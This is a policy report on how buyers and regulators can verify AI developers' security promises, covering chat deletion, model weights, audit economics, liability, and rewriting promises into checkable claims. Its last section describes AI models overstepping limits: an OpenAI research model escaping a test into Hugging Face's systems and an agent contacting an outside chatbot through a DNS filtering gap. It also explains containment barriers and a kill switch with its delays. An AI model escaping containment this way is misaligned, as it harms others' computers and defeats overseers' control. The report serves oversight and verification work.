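# Verifying the security of AI developers: how buyers and regulators can check what companies claim

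## What AI developers must protect, and what outsiders can see of it

Verifying an AI developer's security means checking whether the company protects its data, models and computer systems as well as it claims to. The companies that matter most are the frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by revenue and the computing power they use for training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance instead, counting any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best as frontier. OpenAI alone had hundreds of millions of users in 2025, and nearly all of them trusted its security without verifying it.

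### What a developer holds

The most familiar asset is the data users provide: chats, uploaded files and, from business customers, source code or client records. Protection fails if someone breaks in, an employee reads data without authorization, or a chat remains stored after its owner deletes it. In a leak specific to AI, a model can reproduce passages from its training text, so a company that trains on chats may reveal one user's words to another. These failures can harm both users and the people they write about, who did not sign up for the service.

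Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored as files, and anyone who copies them has the model. A developer can close an abusive customer's account, but it can't stop someone from running a stolen copy on their own machines, and a thief can also train away the model's refusals. The developer loses an expensive product, and other people are put at risk by whatever the thief does next. For this reason, Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, counts protection against theft among the things outsiders need to be confident about before they can regard a developer as harmless.

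Stealing training code or unpublished research does less harm to the public than tampering with it, because theft mainly saves a rival time and money. Someone who can alter the code or the training data can plant a behaviour in a model that millions of people and other companies' products rely on, and none of them would notice until the behaviour appeared.

Finally, developers must protect models in use. Current systems write and run code, browse the web and work inside other services, so if one escapes its restrictions or an attacker hijacks it, it can harm the owners of any computers it reaches, not only the developer. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI, after an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, now confines work that runs model-written code to stronger sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments).

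### Three promises and one screen

Three ordinary promises from AI developers are that deleted chats leave the company's systems within 30 days, that chats aren't used for training if the user switches training off, and that only a few authorised employees can open stored conversations. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) contains a version of each, but its limit on staff access covers only chats that OpenAI was holding for a court case.

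When a user deletes a chat, the app stops listing it in the sidebar, but the record can remain on the company's systems. The training switch shows only what the user chose. The user can't confirm that choice was followed by looking at the model's answers, because one person's chats are such a tiny part of the training data that the answers will look the same whether or not they were included. Occasionally a model repeats something it could only have got from one particular text, which would expose a broken promise, but the absence of such repetition doesn't prove the promise was kept. Users also have no screen showing when an employee opens a conversation, because that record is in the company's own logs.

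Because of a court case, the public knows the exact day on which OpenAI's handling of deleted chats changed. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers joined. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which might show the chatbot reproducing their articles, and objected that OpenAI was deleting some of them. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang turned down a request to preserve everything, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had still not committed to doing so. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

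OpenAI complied immediately and told its users on 5 June, more than three weeks later, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* (2025). In the meantime, users continued to delete chats and open "temporary" ones, and OpenAI kept the contents. The order did not cover customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the text.

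None of this means OpenAI lied, since its retention policy has an exception for data it must keep for legal or security reasons. It also fought the order. Wang refused to reconsider on 16 May. In its objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI argued that the order ignored users' own privacy decisions. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). A ChatGPT user who asked Wang to rescind the order also lost, as TechRadar reported in *New judge’s ruling makes OpenAI keeping a record of all your ChatGPT*. Users could not have told from the product itself whether OpenAI was deleting their chats. Some of the best public evidence that it had been doing so before May came from opponents who accused it of destroying them.

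The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and it agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts tied to web domains the publishers had listed. OpenAI described the remaining data as running from April to September, presumably because chats deleted in mid-April were still within their 30-day retention period when the order arrived. It added that only a "small, audited" legal and security team could access the data, but its post doesn't name the auditor or the audit criteria.

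As the lawsuit continued, Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*) and of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its data (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). Those are allegations, not findings, and in early November the case was still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). Users complained that OpenAI had kept their logs, publishers complained that it had destroyed logs, and both groups depended heavily on OpenAI's own account of what it held. The publishers could at least use a federal court's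 power to demand documents, while users could see only the chat history in their sidebar.

### Terms for claims and checks

Economists call this kind of gap an information asymmetry. The other terms in the table describe ways to state or narrow it, with the 30-day promise as the example throughout.

| Term | Meaning | Applied to "we delete chats within 30 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetry | One side of a deal or rule knows facts that the other side cannot observe | The developer knows whether the record still exists; the user does not |
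| Security claim | A statement by a developer about how it protects data, weights or systems | The promise itself |
| Disclosure | Information that a developer publishes or hands to an authority about itself | A blog post explaining which chats it keeps, and why |
| Verification | Checking a claim against evidence that the party making it does not fully control | An outsider deletes marked test chats, then searches the storage systems on day 31 |
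| Third-party assessment | Any examination by an outside body, from a short model test to a full audit | A security firm spends a week trying to recover deleted chats |
| Audit | A structured examination by an independent body, with access to non-public evidence, against stated criteria | An auditor picks a sample of deletion requests, follows each through databases, logs and backups, and reports every exception to the written policy |
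| Certificate | A statement by an accredited body that a defined set of controls met a standard | The company has a deletion procedure of the kind that the standard requires |

A disclosure is the developer's own account, even when it is long and frank enough to be mistaken for verification. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. This report adds the condition that the developer does not control which records an outsider sees, because a company that chooses the records can usually arrange for the claim to pass.

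A certificate covers only the controls and the part of the company named in its scope. A chat system may lie outside that scope or may have changed since the assessment. An auditor can check whether a company kept a particular promise, but only with access to non-public records, which few outsiders have. Brundage and colleagues, surveying the field as of December 2025, found that most evaluators of frontier models had the same access as ordinary users. These evaluators mainly tested what models can do or tend to do and paid comparatively little attention to the companies that develop them. Even an excellent test of a model doesn't show whether the company deleted a user's chat.

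### Who needs to know, and what they can see

Consumers see the least of a developer's security. They have only a settings page, a privacy policy and the news to go on when deciding whether to paste a letter from their doctor into a chatbot.

Business customers can get more. They can negotiate terms, ask for the reports behind a developer's certificates (usually under a confidentiality agreement) and buy a zero-retention service, which stores nothing. Zero retention mattered in 2025, when the preservation order did not apply to customers who had it but covered small firms on the ChatGPT Team plan along with other users. But zero retention is also a security claim, and customers have no way to observe whether a company is keeping their data.

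Insurers need to estimate how likely a developer is to lose its weights or its customers' data, and what that would cost, but they have little information to base this on. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly understood. Investors have a similar problem, with more at stake. A major backer can question management in private, while an ordinary shareholder has only public information.

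Regulators receive the incident reports that US state laws require and, in the EU, some documents that the public never gets. They also get the frontier AI framework, in which a developer explains how it manages severe risks, including theft of weights. OpenAI (2026) published one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 with California's law and the EU's code of practice in mind. In its two-page security chapter, OpenAI writes that it encrypts unreleased weights, requires multi-party approval and detailed logging for access to them, screens its staff, brings in outside testers and is certified to ISO 27001, a common standard for managing information security. OpenAI covers running models in sandboxes in one sentence, next to staff training under the heading "Insider threats".

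All of this information is useful, and most of it is probably true. But a regulator cannot learn from it how many people can access the weights, whether "multi-party" means two people or five, what problems the last penetration test (a commissioned break-in attempt) found, or whether anyone has fixed them.

### Why not publish everything?

Developers could publish much more than they do, but some of the missing details would help an attacker, such as unpatched flaws, the layout of the internal network, the names of staff who hold the keys, and the patterns of behaviour that trigger an alarm. Brundage and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, and point out that developers already withhold details of how someone might use their models to build biological or chemical weapons. Proving a claim can also compromise privacy. For example, to show the public that it had deleted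 one person's chat, OpenAI would have to open up storage systems full of other people's chats. In his earlier essay, Brundage treats this as the basic problem of arms control, where evidence that would reassure outsiders may also reveal secrets. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because inspectors routinely visit chemical factories to check that nobody is making weapons, while still protecting the owners' intellectual property.

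Much of what remained would not help most readers anyway. Someone who has never run a network would learn little from a complete list of access rules, and even a specialist would need to know which systems it does not cover.

Computer security specialists generally no longer accept the case for keeping a system's design secret. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) traces the argument against it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy has the system. Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." The paper acknowledges that hiding a design helps a little. Relying on it as the main defence is a problem, because flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and secrecy keeps away the people who would have reported them. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore picks encryption methods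 through open contests in which every entrant publishes its full design. Companies use the chosen methods even in products that are otherwise secret.

The history of anonymised data gives less support to secrecy. Organisations released census records and film-viewing histories believing that the people in them could not be identified. Early doubts changed little, and organisations changed their practices only after researchers had publicly re-identified people, when it was too late to take the data back. Companies also argued for decades that openness would ruin them commercially, but *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* finds no sign that openness crippled the security industry.

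How far this applies to AI developers is less certain. Openness only helps if competent people look, and while many researchers will attack a new cipher for prestige, far fewer would study one company's internal access system for free. Kerckhoffs's principle also doesn't require a company to publish its weights, which are closer to the key than to the cipher, as are passwords and unpatched flaws. Retention periods, approval rules and the number of people with access are part of the design. If a developer withholds those details because it says they would help a thief, it is conceding that its protection depends partly on the thief not knowing them, and outsiders can reasonably worry about that.

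Security researchers have a working compromise for details that really are dangerous, which is to report a flaw privately to the company and publish it once the company has had time to fix it. A developer could treat its own test results the same way, showing this year's to a few people bound to confidentiality and publishing last year's once it has fixed the flaws found in those tests.

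## How unverifiable security weakens consumer choice and legal deterrence

Security costs money, and a developer that spends more on it has to recover that cost from customers who mostly can't tell the difference. Economists have studied this kind of market since 1970, usually for simpler goods than AI. Their models show how careful companies can lose out to careless ones even when customers would willingly pay for the extra care. The same lack of information weakens legal deterrence by making offences harder to detect, although the size of the fine matters as much as the chance of detection.

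### From used cars to chatbots

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) begins with the example of used cars. Someone who has owned a car for a year knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price, which reflects the quality of the average car. Owners of good cars think this price is too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then drops, and the price falls further.

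With many grades of quality, this can continue until nobody trades at all. In Akerlof's example, quality varies evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth three-quarters of p to buyers, so they won't pay p. Raising or lowering the price doesn't help. Trade fails here even though nobody lies. Where some sellers do lie, Akerlof counts the harm as including the honest business they drive out as well as their own customers' losses.

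*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses the same idea to explain a common complaint among security engineers, that bad products push out good ones even in fairly competitive markets. In the paper's example, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons are worth $1,000 each. Buyers first offer $2,000, but only lemons are offered for sale at that price, so the price soon falls to $1,000.

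Car buyers can learn from experience, because a lemon breaks down. Other goods are hard to judge even after use, and Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called these "credence goods". Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that economists now use the term for two different situations. In the first, a patient or car owner may not know which treatment or repair they need, but can tell afterwards whether the problem is gone. In the second, someone buying dolphin-friendly tuna knows what they want but can't tell whether they got it.

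Using a chatbot for longer doesn't help a customer learn whether the company deletes her chats, unless something leaks and she can trace it to the company. Competition may not help much either. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modelled competing suppliers and found no equilibrium without fraud. Their result applies only loosely to AI security, because the customers in their model don't know which service they need.

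### How accurate a check has to be

Suppose buyers value a secure AI service at 100 and an insecure one at 40. The secure service costs 80 to supply and the insecure one 30, and half the sellers are secure. If buyers could tell the services apart, secure sellers could charge up to 100 and insecure ones up to 40, and both would cover their costs. Since buyers can't, they will pay only the average value, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, which is less than the 80 a secure seller needs. Secure sellers leave, buyers realise that the remaining services are insecure, and the price drops to 40. Each lost sale of a secure service would have created 20 of value. Without a way to check security, secure sellers could cover their costs only if they made up at least two-thirds of the market, because 40 + 60 × 2/3 = 80.

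Now add an audit that costs each seller 5. Every secure seller passes, and so does a share f of the insecure ones. The two groups were equal in size, so secure sellers make up 1/(1 + f) of those that pass, and buyers of audited services will pay

40 + 60/(1 + f).

A secure seller now needs a price of 85 to cover its costs and the audit. The price reaches 85 only if 60/(1 + f) is at least 45, so f can be at most one third.

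| Share of insecure sellers that pass (f) | Secure share of audited sellers | Price of an audited service | Secure seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 15 |
| 1/5 | 83% | 90 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 75% | 85 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 80 | −5 |
| 1 | 50% | 70 | −15 |

If half the insecure sellers pass, the audit is still informative and raises the price from 70 to 80. But secure sellers would still lose 5 on every sale, so they leave. Some real schemes may have been worse than anything in the table. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) includes the complaint that "approved" products under some badly managed evaluation schemes were less secure than random ones. In this model, that would mean insecure sellers passed more often than secure ones.

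The arithmetic generously assumes that buyers know how many sellers are secure and how often the audit is wrong. It also assumes that buyers care only about the average outcome, so a small risk of something terrible doesn't put them off more than its odds justify. Finally, it assumes that sellers receive the full amount buyers are willing to pay, that all sellers apply for the audit, that no secure seller fails it, and that sellers of each type have the same costs.

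The values of 100 and 40 also include only what security is worth to the customer, but much of the harm from stolen model weights would fall on other people. If buyers valued the secure service at only 60, even when certain it was secure, no audit could keep a seller with costs of 80 in business. With better information, buyers would pay for the security they want, which may be less than everyone else needs.

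The least realistic assumption is probably that each seller's security is fixed, since developers can decide how much to spend on it. Suppose every seller starts out secure and buyers pay 100 for any audited service, leaving each seller a profit of 15. One seller then quietly cuts its costs to 30 and still takes the audit. If it passes, it earns 65. If it fails, it sells at 40 and earns 5. With a false-pass rate of f, its average profit is 5 + 60f, which is more than 15 once f exceeds one sixth. The highest false-pass rate at which an audit still deters developers from cutting security is therefore half the highest rate at which it keeps secure sellers in the market.

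### Why secure sellers can't just say so

A secure seller could try telling customers that it is secure before paying for an audit. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions such claims reveal every seller's quality, even when that quality is poor. Grossman found that this holds for a monopolist too.

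Grossman's example is a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but may be vague. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the label is blank, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects this and writes the true number. Milgrom's salesman can also hide facts but not falsify them. His customers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that any fact he hides is very unfavourable.

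If AI customers behaved like this, they would assume that a developer promising to delete chats "within a reasonable period" keeps them for the longest period anyone could call reasonable. They would also assume that a developer that publishes nothing about how it protects its weights doesn't protect them at all. Lecture notes from MIT describe this principle and the lemons principle as rough inverses. The two differ mainly in whether buyers can check what sellers tell them.

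Grossman contrasts claims that buyers can check, such as the number of apples in a box they can open, with claims too vague for anyone to verify, such as a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. "We maintain strict access controls" is also too vague to verify. "Only 40 employees can open stored chats" is precise, but customers can't check it, and an insecure developer can publish the same sentence just as easily. Readers should therefore learn little from it, so a developer for whom it is true gains little by publishing it. Both models assume that sellers tell the truth, because of laws against false advertising or because a buyer can show afterwards that a claim was false, but neither protection is worth much if nobody can find out whether the claim is true.

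A developer's silence is also hard to interpret. Buyers can treat it as bad news only if they know the developer has the answer, and a developer may never have counted how many people can access its weights. A developer may also stay silent because the detail would help an attacker. Milgrom acknowledged that his result depends on buyers being able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

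Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable facts, and buyers assume that everything he left out is no better than the worst fact he reported. OpenAI's two-page chapter on security could likewise be accurate in every line and still include only the most favourable facts, so a sceptical reader would ask what it left out.

Grossman suggested warranties for goods whose quality is too hard to describe or verify. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a manufacturer built a car but can easily tell when it breaks down, and a promise to pay for breakdowns costs the maker of a bad car more. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, report that AI service providers have been offering customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses) to maintain sales. An indemnity is useful when the customer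 can see a loss and trace it to the provider. But an employee who reads chats without permission causes no visible breakdown, and a company whose client list turns up for sale may have shared it with twenty suppliers and be unable to tell which one leaked it.

Financial markets have an established system for making disclosures credible. In *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue that formal company filings turn private knowledge into publicly verifiable facts that auditors, banks, journalists and courts can use. They noted in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, disclosed less about their finances and operations than listed companies. They also want listed companies to report AI incidents, following the model of the cybersecurity rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023. But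 a filing is more believable than a blog post only because someone may check it and punish false statements.

### When a fine deters neglect

Suppose neglecting security saves a developer $20 million, and the largest fine a regulator can impose is $3 million. (These figures are illustrative; "Enforcing security promises in law" covers actual statutory penalties.) The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. With a 10% chance of detection, it is $0.3 million, so neglect leaves the company $19.7 million better off on average. Even if perfect inspectors made detection certain, the company would still be $17 million better off, so verification can't make neglect unprofitable when the maximum fine is smaller than the saving.

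A bigger fine doesn't remove the need for verification either. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make neglect unprofitable. At 1%, which may be optimistic for a broken promise about deleted chats, it would have to exceed $2 billion. Few legislatures would agree to a fine that large, and a court might hesitate to impose it. Lawmakers who raise only the fine or only the chance of detection may therefore still fail to deter neglect.

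The calculation leaves out several factors. A statute may count each broken promise as a separate violation, so ten could bring the total penalty to $30 million. Regulators can sometimes order a company to fix its systems, which removes the saving. Many managers also obey the law without calculating anything, but a rule against cutting corners has to deter those who do calculate. The largest omission may be the effect of a scandal on the company's business.

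### Whether customers and investors punish breaches

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) is the usual source for the argument that reputation keeps companies honest. In their model, as Rasmusen (1989) summarises it in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers keep quality high to protect the profits they expect from charging more than their costs in future. Akerlof gives brand names a similar role, because disappointed customers can stop buying the brand. The lost profits could be far larger than a fine. If exposure would cost a developer $500 million in future profits, a 4% chance of exposure would cancel out a saving of $20 million.

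That assumes customers leave when they find out. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested this assumption in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, using one of the largest retail breaches of its time. In 2014 thieves took 56 million card numbers from the US chain Home Depot over several months. The company apparently didn't know until a journalist, Brian Krebs, reported it on 2 September. Hydari and colleagues used one large bank's data on debit-card sales for 20 weeks around that date to compare 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with 114 that weren't. They reasoned that angry customers could switch easily only if there was a Lowe's nearby. They found no sign that sales or visits fell more at the stores with competition.

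The study could easily have missed a 10% fall in sales, because the standard error on its sales estimate is about 9%. Its estimate for store visits is more precise, with a standard error of about 3%. The method would also miss any drop that was the same at both groups of stores. Still, Home Depot doesn't seem to have expected customers to leave. In its statement to investors that September, the company mentioned liabilities, litigation and repair costs, but not lost sales.

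Hydari and colleagues also describe a study by Janakiraman and co-authors in which customers did react. After a breach in one of a retailer's sales channels, affected customers spent less in that channel. But some moved to the retailer's other channels, its most loyal customers reacted less, and the effect faded with time. Chatbot users might be less forgiving, since a leaked conversation about an illness, unlike a stolen card number, can't be replaced.

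Researchers have more evidence on share prices, but they disagree about it. Most of it comes from event studies, which compare a company's share price around an announcement with what the price would probably have been without it. *Stock market reactions to favorable and unfavorable information security events*, a review of 80 such studies, found significant effects in 75% of them, mostly within two days of the news.

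*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* casts doubt on this, using data from 2012 to 2022. Share prices often swing more than usual around the announcement of an incident, and those of companies with incidents at about the same time tend to move together. If a test doesn't adjust for these patterns, noise can look like an effect. The study adjusted for both and found no statistically significant effect across the market as a whole.

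Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, looked at 54 reports that 36 companies filed under the SEC's 2023 rule, which covers incidents a reasonable investor would consider important. From the day before the filing to five trading days after it, the companies' shares fell by an average of 3.07%. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. Block didn't subtract movements in the wider market, and with only 54 events, a few bad weeks could affect the averages.

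If a fall of 3% lasted, it would cost the shareholders of a $10 billion company $300 million, a hundred times the fine in the example above. But frontier developers look much more like the larger companies in Block's study, which saw no fall on average. These studies also all start from incidents that became public. Neglect that nobody discovers doesn't drive away customers or lower the share price, so reputational damage depends on detection just as fines do. The evidence suggests that exposure can hurt companies, especially small ones, but it doesn't justify relying on customers and investors to discipline the largest developers.

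### Business buyers, courts and small companies

Ordinary users may be able to rely on expert customers to judge security for them, but only in part. In Akerlof's account, merchants can make money by recognising good cars and guaranteeing them, and large customers of AI developers employ people with comparable expertise. A bank that insists on better protection for model weights also protects people with no connection to it. But much of what the bank can negotiate, such as zero retention, applies only to the bank. Businesses also often serve experts better than their other customers. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

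Expert buyers also have to answer to their employers. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from well-known suppliers, because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong. Buyers therefore have a strong reason not to examine the security of AI developers too closely when those developers are among the best-known companies in the world. Tomei and colleagues favour using insurance, audits and purchasing rules to govern AI, but they don't claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society.

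Liability may be a better answer, because it makes the company pay for harm without anyone having to judge its security in advance. Anderson's best example is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the US, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, who could almost never meet it. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

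Dulleck and colleagues tested every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Sellers learned whether each customer needed a high- or low-quality treatment, then chose which to supply and what price to charge. Liability greatly improved how well the market worked. Reputation, which let customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, had little effect. Competition lowered prices, but sellers who weren't liable still frequently supplied too little.

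Verifiability had at best a minor effect in the experiment, but this is weak evidence against more verification of AI developers. It meant only that customers could see which treatment they had received, so the seller couldn't charge for the expensive one after supplying the cheap one. Customers still didn't know beforehand which one they needed. The experimenters also made liability perfect by removing the option of supplying too little, whereas a real court needs evidence to establish what the company did.

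The cash-machine customers could see that money was missing from their accounts. People whose chats a company has kept or misused have no such sign. Requiring the developer to prove that it kept its promise would help, since it holds the logs, but only once someone has a reason to complain. Damages also come too late for some harms. If a thief used stolen weights in a major attack, the losses could exceed everything the developer owns, and a company has little reason to worry about losses beyond what it could pay.

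Small companies object to the cost of audits. *Regulating Product Communication* cites a 2005 study by Bushee and Leuz, who found that disclosure rules for US over-the-counter share markets raised costs enough to force smaller firms out. The worked example shows how an audit could do the same, if its figures are read as dollars per customer and an audit costs $1 million whatever the size of the company. A developer with 200,000 customers pays $5 per customer, as in the example, while one with 20,000 pays $50. A secure company that charges $100 per customer and has costs of $80 can spend at most $20 per customer on an audit, even if the audit never passes an insecure seller. Secure companies with fewer than 50,000 customers therefore cannot afford one. If buyers assumed that companies without audits were insecure, as they do in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, they would misjudge these companies.

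Laws that apply only above a certain level of revenue or computing power don't impose this cost on small developers directly, but large customers can still demand the same audit from everyone. A cheaper, narrower check might let a small company prove the one or two things its customers most need to know, as long as it doesn't also pass too many insecure companies.

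## Turning a developer's security promises into claims that can be checked

A claim can be checked only if it could turn out to be false, and most of what AI developers publish about their security is too vague for that. For example, nothing an outsider could observe would contradict "we take security seriously". Someone who wants to verify a developer's security therefore usually has to rewrite its promises as specific claims first, which takes careful reading but no access to the company.

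In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which built on an April 2019 workshop, Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed that AI developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can judge more or less likely in the light of evidence and argument. AI companies were adopting ethics principles at the time, but the principles weren't binding, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a company followed its own. Brundage and colleagues compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on the inspections, laws and institutions behind an aircraft rather than on the manufacturer's publicity. The report listed ways to produce evidence, including outside audits, red-team exercises (commissioned attacks), rewards for people who report flaws, records of how a system was built, and secure hardware. Brundage and colleagues also warned that some important claims can't be verified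 at all, and that verification alone wouldn't make developers behave responsibly.

### From a promise to a claim

Their definition leads to a procedure that anyone can follow on paper.

1. Find the promise. Copy the exact words, with the date and the document, because web pages change and a contract may bind a company where a blog post doesn't. Note which models, products and stages of work the promise covers. OpenAI has two frameworks for severe risks, one for its legal duties and one for its own approach, and warns that they may define catastrophic risk differently.
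2. Name the asset and the attacker. Protecting weights from a criminal gang is a different job from protecting them against an employee who already has a password. Sometimes the attacker is the model itself.
3. State what would show the promise to be false. This should be an event that somebody could observe, with a number, a place or a time limit where possible.
4. List the evidence that would reveal such an event. For each item, write down who produces it and who could alter it.
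5. Say who could inspect the evidence. It might be anyone, a customer under a confidentiality agreement, an auditor or only a regulator. If no outsider can see it, record the claim as unverified.

A promise of "industry-standard security" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify the asset being protected, the attacker, the industry, or the standard. If every AI developer protected its model weights badly, each could still truthfully say that it met the industry norm.

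A buyer could ask the developer to replace a vague security promise with "No single employee can copy the weights of an unreleased model out of our training cluster." This claim covers one asset, the weights, and one kind of attacker, an insider acting alone. One successful copy in a supervised test would refute it. The evidence would include access rules, logs of past copies and the result of that test. An auditor could witness the test without seeing the weights. If the developer won't agree to the new wording, the buyer should ask what the developer meant by the original promise.

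Precise claims can also be trivial. "All staff complete security training every year" is easy to check, but it could be true of a company that keeps its weights on an unprotected server. Like Milgrom's salesman, developers will tend to be precise about the things they do well. Readers are more likely to notice what's missing if they first identify the assets and attackers that matter, then look for promises about them.

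### No live internet access during training

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, makes two claims that are specific enough to work through. One is that frontier models train without live internet access. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI had announced the change in October after a series of incidents.

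The first step is to establish the claim's scope. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The offline rule applies to the research stage, so "no live internet access" does not cover all unreleased models. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model in their daily work, before any public release, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk.

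The assets to protect here are other people's computers as well as OpenAI's own, and the attacker is the model in training. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems through an internal service that OpenAI used to import software packages. In September another agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. A simple network diagram might have shown no internet connection in either case.

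The claim would be false if a machine running frontier training exchanged any data with a computer on the public internet. The word "live" also needs a definition. A stored copy of some web pages is presumably allowed, but a service that fetches new pages at the model's request would defeat the purpose. An assessor would want the definition settled in writing before starting the assessment.

A configuration review is the cheapest place to start. OpenAI describes three barriers: sandboxes; virtual machines that separate the model's work from the underlying computer; and a network and cloud boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A reviewer would read the firewall rules, DNS settings and cloud permissions for each. They would also list every internal service the training machines can reach, then check whether any of them can reach the internet, since that was the route in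 July. The review can establish that the written rules block every known route on the day, but it can't rule out an undocumented route, a flaw in the software that applies the rules, or a later change to the rules.

Several months of network and DNS logs would show whether OpenAI's training machines had contacted outside addresses and whether staff had made exceptions. But an empty log shows only that nothing passed along the routes OpenAI records, and OpenAI holds the logs. An assessor can test the logs by sending marked traffic and checking that it appears. If another company runs the data centre, its records of the same traffic are better evidence because OpenAI can't easily edit them.

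For a witnessed drill, the assessor would pick a training job without notice and run a program inside its sandbox that tries to contact a server the assessor controls. If the server receives anything, the claim is false, and OpenAI can't erase the record. If it receives nothing, the drill shows only that those attempts failed on those machines, and a frontier model may find routes that the assessor's program wouldn't. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack the containment continually, so an assessor should ask for the full results of those attacks, including every success and how long each vulnerability had existed.

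An auditor or regulator could inspect all this in confidence and give customers a short finding, such as this invented example: "Between March and May we examined 14 of 20 training clusters, tested them on six unannounced dates and found one route to the internet, which the company closed in two days." A customer can learn more from that finding than from the claim "no live internet access", even though the finding reports a failure.

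### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

The other claim, made in OpenAI's *Control Room*, is that a central off-switch of the same name halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI says that the switch is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, and that output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. 日本時事新聞 explains that the delay arises because permission to run is cached, so it stays valid for a short time before the next check. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. The switch works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers building a stop function into their own programs.

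The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic rule triggers the stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expected staff to pause the activity within another 30 if they couldn't rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, the model would keep running for an hour and 35 seconds after the concern surfaced.

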